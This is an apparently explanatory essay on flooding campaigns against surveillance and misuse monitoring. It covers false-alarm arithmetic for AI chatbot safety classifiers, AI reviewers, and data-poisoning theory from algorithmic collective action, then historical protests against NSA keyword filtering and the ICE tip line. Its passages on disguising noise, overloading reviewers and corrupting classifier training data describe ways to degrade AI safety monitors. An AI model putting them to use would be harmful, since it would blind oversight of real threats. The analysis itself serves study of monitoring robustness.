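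Another difficulty is that test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids a common performance measure that changes with the share of harmful examples, and reports recall at a false positive rate below 10% instead. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a 10% rate would give the company in the example ten million false alarms a day. Outsiders also can't easily check how deployed systems perform. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems.

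### Keyword lists, long campaigns and software

A keyword list would do much worse than a classifier. Suppose it has the same 90% recall but flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and every protest message. On an ordinary day it produces 100,000 false alarms, and without triage the reviewers find only 18 of the 90 real cases, so the monitor is already failing before any protest. The protest adds 500,000 false alarms, and the reviewers then find only 3.

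A one-day flood with no triage leaves reviewers with about 290,000 unread conversations. They can reduce this backlog by about 9,900 a day, so clearing it takes 29 days. If they read the oldest flags first, a real threat from the day after the protest waits about two weeks. Reading each new day's flags first and using only spare time for the backlog would prevent most of the lasting damage, because new threats would get same-day attention and only cases from the day of the protest would wait.

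If the protest continued every day for months, the backlog would never clear, but the company would have time to hire reviewers and retrain its classifiers. In June 2026, after a report that users could bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and release a classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, after several weeks of rewriting its rules and retraining, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

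An 85% cut in flagged protest messages would leave 45,000 a day in the example, and without further triage the reviewers would find 33 of the 90 real cases. That would be a big improvement, but not enough on its own. The 85% figure may also be optimistic, because Anthropic started from a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology and so had many easy mistakes to remove, and biology students weren't changing their questions to keep triggering it.

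Software that sent messages on each user's behalf would greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If it sent 100 a day per user, 165 people could fill the spare capacity without triage, compared with 3,300 people typing five messages each. If triage removed 99% of the noise, it would still take about 16,500 people. But software might also produce noise that is easier to recognise, which is better tested by experiment than by calculation.

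Much of the software's advantage depends on reviewers handling every message separately. If they reviewed accounts instead, 100,000 protesters could create at most 100,000 cases, however many messages each sent. Even in the original example, where people type their own messages, reviewing by account would cut the protest's contribution from 300,000 cases to about 99,000. The company could then let 10% of these cases through triage instead of 3.3%, provided that reading a whole account took no longer than reading one conversation.

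### AI models as first reviewers

AI models can do much of the reading before a person gets involved. In the system OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a model trained to reason about safety then decides whether the content is dangerous enough to block. Accounts that reach a certain level of risk may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one.

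A system like this could absorb a lot of noise. In the test on Claude traffic, a probe sent about 5.5% of queries to a stronger classifier, which helped decide whether to flag them. At that rate, the company in the example would already send 5.5 million queries a day to the stronger classifier. If all 500,000 protest messages reached it too, its workload would grow by about 9%, which the company could handle by paying for more computing power.

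The extra checks needn't be very expensive, either. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that putting a cheap filter in front of its most expensive classifier cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

Requiring a case to trigger two checks in a row can also raise precision sharply, as a calculation in *Agentic Security* (2026) shows. Suppose 5% of cases are real, the first check has 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate, and the second has 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The rates multiply, so overall recall falls to 76.5%, but the false positive rate falls to 3%. Precision rises from 14% to 57%.

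This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and the paper calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". A company can reduce the problem by combining different kinds of detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

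Disguised noise is hard to filter out this way. If the first check flags a protest message because it reads like a real threat, the second may flag it for the same reason. Suppose an AI reviewer keeps 95% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the harmless ones, including the protest messages. The human reviewers then receive about 31,000 conversations and find 55 of the 90 real cases. If the AI reviewer dismisses 99% of the harmless ones, they receive about 3,200 and find 86. Its accuracy on deliberate fakes matters much more than the number of conversations it can read.

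Even the better of these results would not justify referring conversations to the police without human review. Of those 3,200 conversations, about 3,100 are harmless. A company that reported all of them automatically would send the police details of about 36 harmless people for every dangerous one.

### Behaviour that the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they open. During a flood with no triage, only one flagged conversation in about 3,400 is real, and a reviewer could easily dismiss it after a day of reading fake threats. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. If reviewers overlooked half the real cases they opened, the company with excellent triage would find 43 instead of 86, even though they could still easily read the whole queue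 each day.

Managers' reactions are just as hard to predict. They might dismiss whole categories of flags to get through the week and never restore them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect cyberattacks, describes an exception that a maintainer added to reduce false alarms. The exception remained unchanged for three and a half years, despite a note that users should replace it with something narrower. Or a company that had just been criticized for missing a killer might lower its threshold during a protest and make the queue even longer.

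The participants might not behave as assumed either. The example has 100,000 people who each send five messages, but real protesters might lose interest after one or start sending jokes. How many would join also depends on what they think they are risking.

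## Whether protest messages can mislead a classifier as it learns

Companies retrain their classifiers, and a new version may learn from examples that a protest produced. It could then keep making mistakes long after the reviewers had cleared their backlog. Calculations of the effects of flooding mostly omit this risk because they treat the detector as fixed.

Protest messages could enter the training data through ordinary conversations, reviewers' decisions about flagged conversations, or the results of appeals. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows conversations flagged for safety review to be used to train models for the company's Trust and Safety team. This applies even to users who have opted out of training, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use its Gemini models, rules out training any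 model on the data logged for abuse monitoring. The same protest might therefore affect the next classifier at one company but not at another.

### Why a rare signal needs few people

Algorithmic collective action is researchers' term for people coordinating changes to their own data so that a company's model learns what they want it to. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) developed the theory with platform workers in mind, such as freelancers whose résumés are sorted by software. In this case, each training example is a résumé labelled with a skill. Members of the collective agree on a signal, such as an unusual formatting symbol, add it to their résumés and attach the label they want, perhaps "web developer". They succeed if the trained classifier gives that label to other résumés containing the symbol.

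*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by two of the same researchers, gives the simplest form of their result:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ

Here α (alpha) is the collective's share of the training data, and 1 − α is everyone else's share. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary examples that already contain the signal. S(α) is the success rate, the chance that the classifier gives the label the collective wants to a random ordinary example after someone adds the signal to it. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so the true success rate may be higher.

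A collective that uses a rare signal can be small because the classifier gives a text the label that most often accompanies it in the training data. The collective only has to outnumber the other users whose texts contain the same signal. In the formula, (1 − α) × ξ is the share of the data that contains the signal but comes from outside the collective, and α is the collective's share. If the outside share is much smaller than α, the collective is almost certain to succeed.

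| Ordinary data that already contains the signal | Share of training data that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 50% |

This version assumes that the classifier is the best possible one for its data and that ordinary examples containing the signal all have some other label. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates a fuller version, which multiplies the subtracted term by ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε). Δ (delta) measures how much less likely the desired label is, in the worst case, than the most likely label among ordinary examples with the signal. ε (epsilon) measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one. With the best possible classifier, the factor is Δ, so a collective needs less data when ordinary examples with the signal don't strongly favor another label. If Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the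 factor is 1.25, and the collective needs up to a quarter more data.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. In more than 2,000 training runs, they trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, varying the share of training résumés they altered. They then added the symbol to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the desired skill. When they changed both text and labels, they could consistently control the prediction by altering well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

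When the researchers changed only the text, they had to use résumés that already had the desired label. They had to change about 10% of those, which was 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on how common the skill was. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first. The text-only case is closer to the situation of chatbot users, who write the messages but don't decide how the company labels them.

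Protesters would also find it harder to disrupt a misuse monitor than the figure of 125 résumés suggests. If the classifier learned to treat an odd protest slogan as a sign of misuse, the extra false alarms would fall on messages containing the slogan, which hardly anyone outside the protest would write. To disrupt the monitoring of other users, protesters would have to change how the classifier treats common expressions, such as "my boss is going to kill me", and that requires a much larger share of the data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between planting a new association, which can exploit a rare signal, and removing an existing one, which means competing with all the ordinary data that supports it.

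The success rate is also an average over ordinary examples. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, the classifier could call 99.9% of conversations with the signal harmless and still flag every dangerous one. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a planted signal would hide real misuse.

### Groups that disagree and training that limits their influence

A real protest would probably be less orderly than the one in the theory. Battiloro and colleagues worked out what happens when several groups act on the same classifier. If four groups each supply 1% of the training data and attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 4%. If their signals don't overlap, each group counts as only 1%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, groups of equal size cancel each other's guarantees.

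In experiments on résumés, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) found cases in which two groups each had nearly 100% success alone but only about 25% when both acted at once. Mistakes within a single group can also reduce its success. In *Sync or Sink*, a collective with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% success to below 60% when up to half its members used the wrong symbol and random labels. A group half that size did better with 10% of its members making mistakes than the larger group did with 40%.

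These results offer a company limited reassurance, because they measure success at teaching the classifier one particular association. Participants in a noise campaign may be content to make the classifier worse in any way. The study of two collectives calls such a group a "broad based demoter" but does not test one. Contradictory messages that ruin a plan to promote web developers might suit participants who only want to confuse the classifier.

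Organisers would also struggle to predict the effect of a campaign. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) show in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* how members of a group can pool their own data to estimate a guaranteed success rate before they act. In a simulation with a million car ratings, a group that wanted certain SUVs rated "Poor" needed about 10% of the data for a guarantee, though just under 5% was enough in practice. About 3% was enough to stop the classifier from rating them "Excellent". But the method requires members to know the labels on their own data and the size of the whole dataset. Chatbot users normally learn how the company has labelled a conversation only if it warns or bans them, so protesters would have little idea whether they were having any effect.

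A company could also train its classifier with differential privacy, which guarantees that the trained model would be almost the same whether or not any one record was in the data. The usual method caps how much each example can change the model in a training step and then adds random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this method on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs of objects and bank marketing records. In all four, a collective needed a larger share of the data to succeed when the privacy guarantee was stricter.

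Stricter privacy also made the models less accurate, and Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms can't rely on it to block collectives without making their models uncompetitive. The tradeoff could be particularly bad for misuse monitoring, because real threats are rare and a method that limits what the classifier can learn from a few examples would also limit what it learns from those threats. The privacy guarantee applies to each record separately, so someone who sent 100 messages would have 100 chances to influence the model unless the company grouped messages by account.

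### The data a company chooses and the labels reviewers give it

In the theory, the company trains on whatever its users supply, including their labels. A company that builds a misuse classifier can be more selective about its data, which greatly affects α. In the earlier example, a company with 100 million conversations a day received 500,000 protest messages in one day and flagged 300,000 of them.

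| Training data | Protest messages as a share |
|---|---|
| Synthetic or expert-written examples only | 0% |
| A year of all conversations | 0.001% |
| All conversations from the day of the protest | 0.5% |
| Flagged conversations from the day of the protest | 97% |

Some misuse classifiers learn mainly from synthetic data, which protesters can't add to directly. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that language models generated from a written set of rules. A classifier is most exposed to protest messages when it is trained on recently flagged conversations, which are tempting to use because reviewers have already labelled them.

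Those labels could be wrong in either direction. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 conversations flagged during the flood, without triage, and only about 6 are real cases. If they mistakenly mark 1% of the harmless ones as misuse, they create about 200 false examples alongside the 6 true ones. On an ordinary day, the same error rate would produce about 100 false examples and 90 true ones. A classifier trained on the protest day's labels would learn to flag more messages like the protesters', which would make the next flood worse.

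A second reviewer could check those 200 conversations quickly. If the second reviewer also made mistakes 1% of the time, independently of the first, only about two false examples would remain. The mistakes wouldn't be independent for disguised noise, because a message that fooled one careful reader would be more likely to fool another.

If hurried reviewers also dismissed three of the six real cases as part of the protest, half of the day's misuse cases would enter the training data labeled as harmless.

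Appeals can correct some of a classifier's mistakes, but mostly wrongful punishments, because people whose misuse goes undetected have no reason to appeal. A company that retrained its classifier on successful appeals would therefore collect many examples of harmless text that looked alarming and hardly any of threats the classifier had missed. This imbalance would be much greater after a protest that led to many wrongful bans.

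### Learning to ignore real threats

Protest messages could mislead the classifier even if reviewers correctly labelled all 300,000 flagged ones as harmless, because the company would then have many alarming texts with harmless labels. Real cases made up about 0.9% of flagged conversations before the protest and 0.03% during it. If the company retrained its classifier on the protest day's flags to estimate the probability of misuse, the estimate for any text it couldn't distinguish from the protest messages would fall to about a thirtieth of its previous level. If the company kept flagging only texts above 0.5%, it would miss real threats that read like protest messages.

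The effect depends on how well the protesters disguise their messages. A classifier can learn to recognise a copied joke by features that real threats don't share, so thousands of labelled copies would do little harm. Well-disguised messages have few such features, so the classifier can learn to treat them as harmless only by treating similar real threats as harmless too.

Developers can reduce the effect by fixing the proportions of misuse and harmless text in the training data, so that a flood of harmless examples doesn't make misuse look rarer. But if protest messages replaced other kinds of harmless text, so that alarming messages grew from a small part of the harmless examples to most of them, the classifier would still learn that alarming language is weaker evidence of misuse.

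Drift of this kind would be hard to notice because it would look like an improvement at first. The classifier would flag fewer conversations, reviewers would have less to read, and fewer users would complain about wrongful bans. Anthropic diverted about 85% fewer biology requests after deliberately correcting an overcautious classifier, but a classifier that had started to miss real threats would also produce fewer flags. Reviewers can count the false alarms in their queue, but they may not learn of a missed threat until someone gets hurt.

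Companies can look for missed cases outside the review queue. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations, including where its safety classifiers flag too much or too little. Such a tool might reveal that a classifier had stopped flagging a whole category of threats, but a few dangerous conversations among hundreds of thousands of similar protest messages would be much harder to find.

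No company appears to have published measurements of how a misuse classifier changed after a burst of insincere messages, so the size of the risk is unknown. The obvious precaution is to keep protest messages out of the training data, but disguised noise is the hardest kind to exclude and would do the most damage if included.

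## Campaigns against keyword surveillance of email and phone calls

Activists have organised several noise campaigns against intelligence agencies, usually the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and searches them by computer. The organisers assumed that the computers looked for alarming words, and most hoped that sending enough of these words would overload the computers or the analysts who read the results.

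### A proposal and an immediate objection

In *Suggestion for Public Echelon counter-measures*, Isosaari (1999) proposed a way to overload Echelon, an NSA system that intercepted international communications passing through satellites (Duncan Campbell, *Inside Echelon*). He posted the proposal to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. He wanted everyone to mention bombings, spying or chemical weapons in their answering machine greetings, email signatures and faxes, and at the end of phone calls. He thought Echelon would probably be unable to cope if every privacy activist and concerned citizen joined in.

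An anonymous subscriber replied within a day, in Cypherpunks' *Re* (1999), that people had suggested this several times before. The subscriber argued that protesters would need to send a very large volume of messages that computers could not feasibly tell apart from the ones analysts wanted, not just messages full of flagged words. The subscriber also warned that the agencies might be able to change Echelon to ignore the nuisance, and called the hope of millions of participants "kinda absurd".

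The subscriber thought encryption might work better, because it would hide real messages from the agencies instead of adding false ones. Chatbot users can't use encryption to hide their messages from the company that runs the chatbot, because the chatbot has to read a message to answer it.

### Jam Echelon Day

Nine months later, Robert Kemp, an activist from Michigan, called for a day of action on 21 October 1999. In *Global JAM ECHELON Day*, mea culpa (1999) forwarded his appeal to a security mailing list. The appeal asked people to send at least one email containing at least 50 suspicious keywords. They didn't need to know which words Echelon looked for, or even to write sentences, because its computers supposedly could not understand language.

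Kemp chose the day before Stop Police Brutality Day so that activists could email each other about its protests while Echelon was busy. The noise was therefore partly a way to hide other people's messages, although those messages were about political protests.

Planning for Jam Echelon Day was chaotic. On 6 October, Wired reported that a separate group, the American Justice Federation, would hold the event on 18 October. Hack Story's *Jam Echelon Day* includes the original messages in which Kemp's side accused the group of sabotage. Linda Thompson, the federation's chair, replied that she had never heard of the day and had repeatedly told Wired so. Wired corrected the date. It had also printed a long list of suggested keywords, ranging from weapons and government agencies to politicians' names. The organisers also posted template emails, as the sceptical writer nettimes_roving_reporter (1999)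 pointed out three days before the event.

Anyone at the NSA could therefore have read the date, the keywords and some of the messages in advance. In an email of 8 October that Hack Story reproduces, a critic who signed himself t byfield called the plan "amazingly naive", because the people who ran Echelon would know about it and could work around a single day of trouble. Some internet users had also already been putting blocks of "spook fodder" in their email signatures for at least seven years, so any filter that scanned email had probably processed such noise before.

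Nobody knows how many people took part. Kemp claimed supporters all over the world and translations into French, German and Russian, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune report republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999). Byfield wrote of "tens of thousands", but that was a guess made two weeks beforehand. If 50,000 people had each sent one email of 50 keywords, the total would have been 2.5 million words. The fastest internet connections in general use could carry about three million words a second, according to Campbell's (1999) report for the European Parliament, *Development of surveillance technology and risk of abuse of economic information*. The protest would have filled one such connection for less than a second, so it could not have strained the system by volume alone. It could have mattered only if a large share of the emails had got through the filters to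 an analyst.

Even the organisers' sympathisers doubted that the protest would have any effect. In the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*, Wayne Madsen of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said he expected "a lot of laughter" inside the NSA. Campbell agreed that the protest would not work, since the agencies were used to screening out noise from enemies. Both men knew a lot about Echelon, but they were making predictions from outside the agencies. The NSA declined to comment or to confirm that such a system existed.

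### How the NSA compared documents

Before the event, The Register's *Scheme to crash US Echelon net snoop ops hatched* gave a more technical reason to expect it to fail. The NSA had developed a way to sort text without using keywords. The agency's surviving fact sheet, *Information Sorting and Retrieval by Language or Topic* (2009), explains that the technique relies only on examples that the user provides, such as existing documents. Schneier (1994), in *"Interesting Stuff" Checkers at the NSA*, had posted a flyer about it to public discussion groups five years before Jam Echelon Day.

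Marc Damashek, the inventor, worked for the US Department of Defense at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. He received a patent in May 1995, as Damashek (1995), in *Method of retrieving documents that concern the same topic*, records. A few months earlier, he had described the method in the journal Science. As Damashek explains in *Gauging Similarity with n-Grams*, it works as follows:

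1. The software reduces a text to capital letters and spaces, then slides a window five characters wide along it, one character at a time. "BOMB PLOT" produces five strings, beginning with "BOMB" and a space, then "OMB P", and so on.
2. It counts each string and divides by the total number of strings, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. It subtracts the average shares in a background collection of documents. This removes strings from phrases such as "and the", which appear in almost any English text.
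4. It does the same to an example document on the subject the analyst wants, and measures how closely the two sets of results match.

The similarity score is

S = Σ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(yⱼ − νⱼ) ÷ √(Σ(xⱼ − μⱼ)² × Σ(yⱼ − νⱼ)²)

xⱼ is the share of string j in the message, and yⱼ is its share in the example document. μⱼ (mu) and νⱼ (nu) are their respective background averages, and Σ means adding up over all strings. A score of 1 means the two texts depart from the background in exactly the same way, while a score near 0 means they are largely unrelated.

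A list of alarming words scores poorly because it covers too many subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an example document about heroin smuggling has 200 distinctive strings left after the subtraction, all with equal weight. A real smuggler's message also has 200 and shares 80 of them with the example, so it scores 80 ÷ √(200 × 200), or 0.40. A protest email with 50 words about militias, presidents, rifles and drugs has 300 and shares only 10, so it scores 10 ÷ √(200 × 300), or about 0.04. The words about presidents and rifles lower the score because they increase the bottom of the fraction but not the top.

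The protest emails would also resemble one another. Damashek describes software that groups similar documents, labels each group with its characteristic words and lets the user discard a whole group based on its label.

The method ignores grammar and meaning, and Damashek notes that related terms alone can be enough to identify a topic. The Register therefore went too far in suggesting that an email would need realistic phrases, such as a message about forty pounds of heroin arriving by speedboat. The protest lists did badly because they jumped between subjects, and writing them out as sentences would not have helped much.

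The Register was also too quick to conclude that the NSA "appears not to track keywords at all". The fact sheet advertised one technique to businesses and did not describe everything the agency used. Campbell's report calls keyword recognition "fundamental" to Echelon and says the NSA was still developing the comparison method, but Damashek says the method had already been in practical government use for several years. The two accounts are compatible if the NSA used both methods. A keyword filter may well have flagged some protest emails that other software then rejected. PC World (2000) reported that a study for the European Parliament found that Echelon passed on only about ten in every million intercepted items for detailed analysis, and that even fewer reached a person.

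Isosaari's suggestions for the telephone probably had no effect. Campbell found no evidence that any agency was using software to detect keywords in phone calls, or that such software was accurate enough to be useful. One research system he describes detected between 45% and 68% of its target keywords and produced ten false alarms an hour per keyword. With 22 keywords, that is 220 false alarms an hour even without a protest campaign.

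### The repeat in 2001

When activists repeated the event on 21 October 2001, they no longer aimed to jam Echelon. Their press release, published in LinuxSecurity's *Global Monitoring System, ECHELON, has its day* (2001), said they wanted to bring attention to the system. McCullagh's *Jam Echelon day is today, definitely not a publicity stunt* (2001), sent out the same day, includes a message in which they said they had "no real intent" to overload it. They wrote that Echelon would hardly notice even if every email user in the European Union sent the entire list of trigger words.

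The organizers wanted to get people talking about privacy and encryption. They reported more than 30 copies of their website in seven languages, but didn't say how many people had sent emails in either year. The date can't have helped, since it fell less than six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

The organisers also thought that Echelon did not monitor communications within the United States, so most American participants would have needed someone in Europe to write to. Protesters against a chatbot company would not have this problem, because everything they type goes directly to the system they want to disrupt, but the company would know which account had sent it.

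### A prank and two browser extensions in 2013

Within days of Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013, Chris Baker and Mike Lacher, two creative directors at BuzzFeed, set up a protest website called Troll the NSA, The Daily Dot reported. It asked people to call or email someone at 7 p.m. on Wednesday 12 June and use a script full of terrorist-sounding keywords. About 20,000 people had shared the site beforehand, according to Mic's *PRISM Scandal*, but there seems to be no count of the actual calls and emails.

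The organisers described the site as "a fun comment on the current controversy" in Roll Call's *Prankster wants to jam NSA lines* (2013). The NSA's press office said it was "aware" of the plan, according to Roll Call's *NSA Is 'Aware' of Impending Trolling*. On LibrePlanet (2013), a mailing list for free software supporters, Michał Woźniak said the event would work much better if everyone wrote their own message, because the NSA had probably already set its filters to ignore the shared one.

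That September, Jeff Lyon developed Flagger, a browser extension that added random alarming words to the address of every website the user visited, according to Quartz's *New browser extensions let you hit the NSA where it hurts*. Lyon told the Associated Press that he wanted a "critical mass" of people "flooding the Internet with noise". Mendoza reported in *Growing backlash to government surveillance* (2013) that Flagger had 2,000 users by mid-October. She considered it more of a political statement than a real obstacle for intelligence agents.

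One reviewer on *Flagger*'s Chrome Web Store page noticed that the extension put the same label in front of its keywords on every site, which would make them easy to filter out. Others complained that pages would not load or that they could no longer open their email, and asked for a way to switch the extension off on certain sites. Most people will probably remove a protest tool fairly soon if it stops them from reading their email.

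ScareMail was a better-designed tool, made for Gmail by Ben Grosser, an artist who studies how software affects society. Grosser explains in *ScareMail* (2013) that the tool added a different nonsense story to each email's signature so that the NSA could not simply filter out copies. He started with Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, replaced its nouns and verbs with alarming ones, and used a statistical model to generate new text in the same style. Because the NSA's search terms were secret, he borrowed a list that the Department of Homeland Security had used to search social media.

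Grosser argued that "a search that returns everything is a search that returns nothing of use". That is true of a search for single words, but the Homeland Security list included common words such as "plot", "facility", "wave" and "dock". An agency that relied on them would have had far too many results before ScareMail existed, so it must have had some other way to narrow them down. ScareMail's stories also shared Bradbury's style of dialogue and sometimes his characters' names, so software that compared whole texts might have grouped them together even though no two were identical. TrackMeNot's fake searches face the same risk.

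Grosser does not say how many people used ScareMail and claims no measured effect. He told The Daily Illini (*Browser add-on hopes to disrupt NSA email filter*, 2013) that he saw himself as an artist whose program added "meaningless text" to email. Galleries and festivals in several countries showed ScareMail, and it won an award in Stuttgart in 2015.

Encryption attracted far more people than Flagger did. Mendoza reports that people loaded PGP, a free encryption program, about 600 times a day in the month before Snowden's disclosures and 1,380 times a day two months after they began. At the later rate, people loaded PGP as many times in a day and a half as Flagger had users in total.

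### Publicity

All of these campaigns got some press coverage, though it is hard to say how much difference it made. Tech Monitor (1999) called Jam Echelon Day the latest in a long line of "apparently futile" online protests but said it might have raised public awareness. The newsletter lambda (1999) reported that people had talked about Echelon a lot more since the event. Less than four weeks after Jam Echelon Day, the American Civil Liberties Union launched a website about Echelon, which ACLU (1999) presented as a way to encourage public discussion.

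However, Echelon was already becoming a political issue. The European Parliament had commissioned reports in 1997 and 1999, and US congressman Bob Barr already supported hearings. The protest gave journalists an entertaining reason to write about a rather technical subject, but the ACLU might have launched its website anyway. In 2013 the NSA was already on front pages around the world, and the campaigns probably added very little to the coverage. They did produce some lighter stories, such as Nextgov's *How to Get NSA's Attention (It's Art)* (2013), about a man who wanted the government to read emails about his new cat.

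### Effects on surveillance

There is no evidence that any of the campaigns overwhelmed analysts, made an agency less sensitive to real threats, corrupted its data or persuaded it to stop monitoring. Byfield suspected that Jam Echelon Day would even help the NSA, by giving it a case study of how a protest spreads, how many people join and what they imagine the authorities find threatening.

Secrecy makes the lack of evidence hard to interpret. Simon Davies, who ran the campaign group Privacy International, guessed in 1999 that understanding the effects of such a protest might take ten years. Two sets of figures that later became public help a little, although neither involves protesters.

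Germany's foreign intelligence service searches international traffic for terms connected with dangers such as terrorism. In 2010 its terrorism terms matched 10,213,329 communications, nearly all of them emails, according to a court decision published by Omnilex (2014). The service judged 29 of these relevant, or about one in 350,000, and none of the 29 was an email. If protesters had sent 100,000 emails that matched the terms, they would have added about 1% to the year's total. The service must already have had some way to discard matches in bulk.

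German intelligence's keyword matches across all subjects rose from about 7 million in 2009 to more than 37 million in 2010, according to EDRi's *Internet communications heavily monitored by German intelligence services*. In 2011 they fell to nearly 3 million, according to *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*. The service did not give up monitoring after the fivefold increase, which was larger than most protest organisers could hope to cause. It is unclear from these figures whether the service missed anything important in 2010.

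In the second case, noise did disrupt surveillance, but by accident. In September 2011, somebody hacked the Yahoo account of a person the NSA was watching because of a suspected link to Iran's Quds Force, and used it to send spam. Some of the spam went to email groups with hundreds or thousands of members. *Content Acquisition Optimization*, a set of leaked NSA slides, explains that the agency collected the spam because it was collecting messages connected with that address. It then collected a recipient's inbox again each time the recipient viewed it without deleting the spam. Some recipients added the address to their contacts, and the NSA began collecting their address books too.

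After nine days, the agency stopped collecting on the Iranian's account and several of that person's contacts at the affected collection points, according to a Washington Post report that emptywheel quotes in *Remarkably Timed Spamouflage, Scary Iran Plot Edition*. The slides call this "emergency" removal. They also mention more than a dozen other targets, some relevant to the political transition in Libya, that the agency dropped within two weeks because a chat program was generating too much data.

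Spam from one hacked account disrupted the NSA's surveillance, as thousands of protesters had hoped to do. The spam needed no alarming words because it came from an address the NSA was already watching, and the system collected nearly everything connected with that address. The agency then did the most serious damage itself when it stopped watching people it considered important. It could have avoided much of the problem by storing only its targets' own inboxes and address books, which, according to the slides, would have cut the volume going into one of its main databases by more than 90%.

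## Floods of false reports to public tip lines

Outsiders never learned what happened to the emails that protesters hoped would overwhelm the intelligence agencies, but public tip lines are easier to study. The operator publishes a phone number or web form for anyone to use, so protesters know where to send false reports, and leaks or records requests sometimes reveal how the staff coped.

### Calls about space aliens

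On 26 April 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) opened a telephone line called VOICE, short for Victims of Immigration Crime Engagement. Its stated purpose was to help victims of crimes committed by deportable immigrants, but critics thought its real purpose was to make immigrants look like criminals. Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017) explained that the launch coincided with "Alien Day", a celebration of the *Alien* films. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had co-founded a political action committee, encouraged people to call and report crimes by extraterrestrials. He also called the line himself, gave the operator some false information, and then claimed that a UFO had abducted him. The operator promised to make a note of it.

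Internal emails that The Verge obtained the following year contradicted an ICE spokesperson's statement that the line "was not disrupted". On the day after the launch, VOICE received more than 16,400 calls, according to Hacking Immigration Law's *Prank Calls Brought ICE Hotline to a Standstill* (2018), a repost of The Verge's report. Only about 2,100 reached a queue, where callers waited up to 79 minutes, and operators answered 260, or 1.6% of the total. An official estimated that ICE would need 400 more operators if calls continued at that rate. The next day, calls fell to about 9,400, and operators answered about 3%, or roughly 280.

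Operators therefore answered about the same number of calls on both days, probably as many as they could. A crime victim was no more likely to get through than someone reporting a flying saucer, because operators couldn't tell the calls apart before answering. Snopes called four times the day after the launch and got a recorded message each time.

Few victims seem to have called, though. On the day with 9,400 calls, operators tagged 0.6% of the calls that came through as requests for victim services and 6.7% as reports of crime. If those percentages refer to answered calls, they amount to about two and 19 people, respectively, but others may have given up before reaching an operator.

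ICE deliberately said little about the pranks because staff worried that publicity would bring more of them. The flood subsided. By the end of September, VOICE had handled 4,602 calls and classed 2,515 as unrelated or commentary, BuzzFeed News reported. That total must exclude unanswered calls, since it is far lower than the number of calls from a single day in April. Over the same five months, staff referred 843 calls to local ICE officers and 127 victims to specialists who could help them find social services, according to ICE's *Quarterly Report* (2018).

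McCoy had vowed to continue until the line shut down. The severe disruption lasted at least two days, but the line was still running 20 months later. According to a quarterly ICE report, it received 718 calls in the last three months of 2018, of which 256 concerned services it offered.

### What the call logs contained

Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 VOICE call logs from 2017 to find out whether the noise differed from the real reports in length, range of subjects and wording. This appears to be the most detailed measurement of any noise campaign.

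They first used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each log into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compressed the lists and ran a program that finds dense groups of neighbouring points. Each group, or cluster, roughly corresponds to a topic, and the program sets the number of clusters automatically.

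When Laufer and Grupen clustered all the logs, seven clusters appeared to contain real reports. Many of the others were clearly noise, such as UFO sightings, political opinions, insults, silence and music. They concluded that a person could identify the obvious pranks by glancing at the clusters instead of reading every log.

Next, they separated the noise from the real reports by hand and clustered each set on its own. The noise formed 34 clusters and the real reports only 13. Pranksters can talk about anything, but most people who wanted to use the service asked for information or offered a tip.

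To measure how closely the noise resembled real reports, they used cosine distance:

D = 1 − (v · r) ÷ (|v| × |r|)

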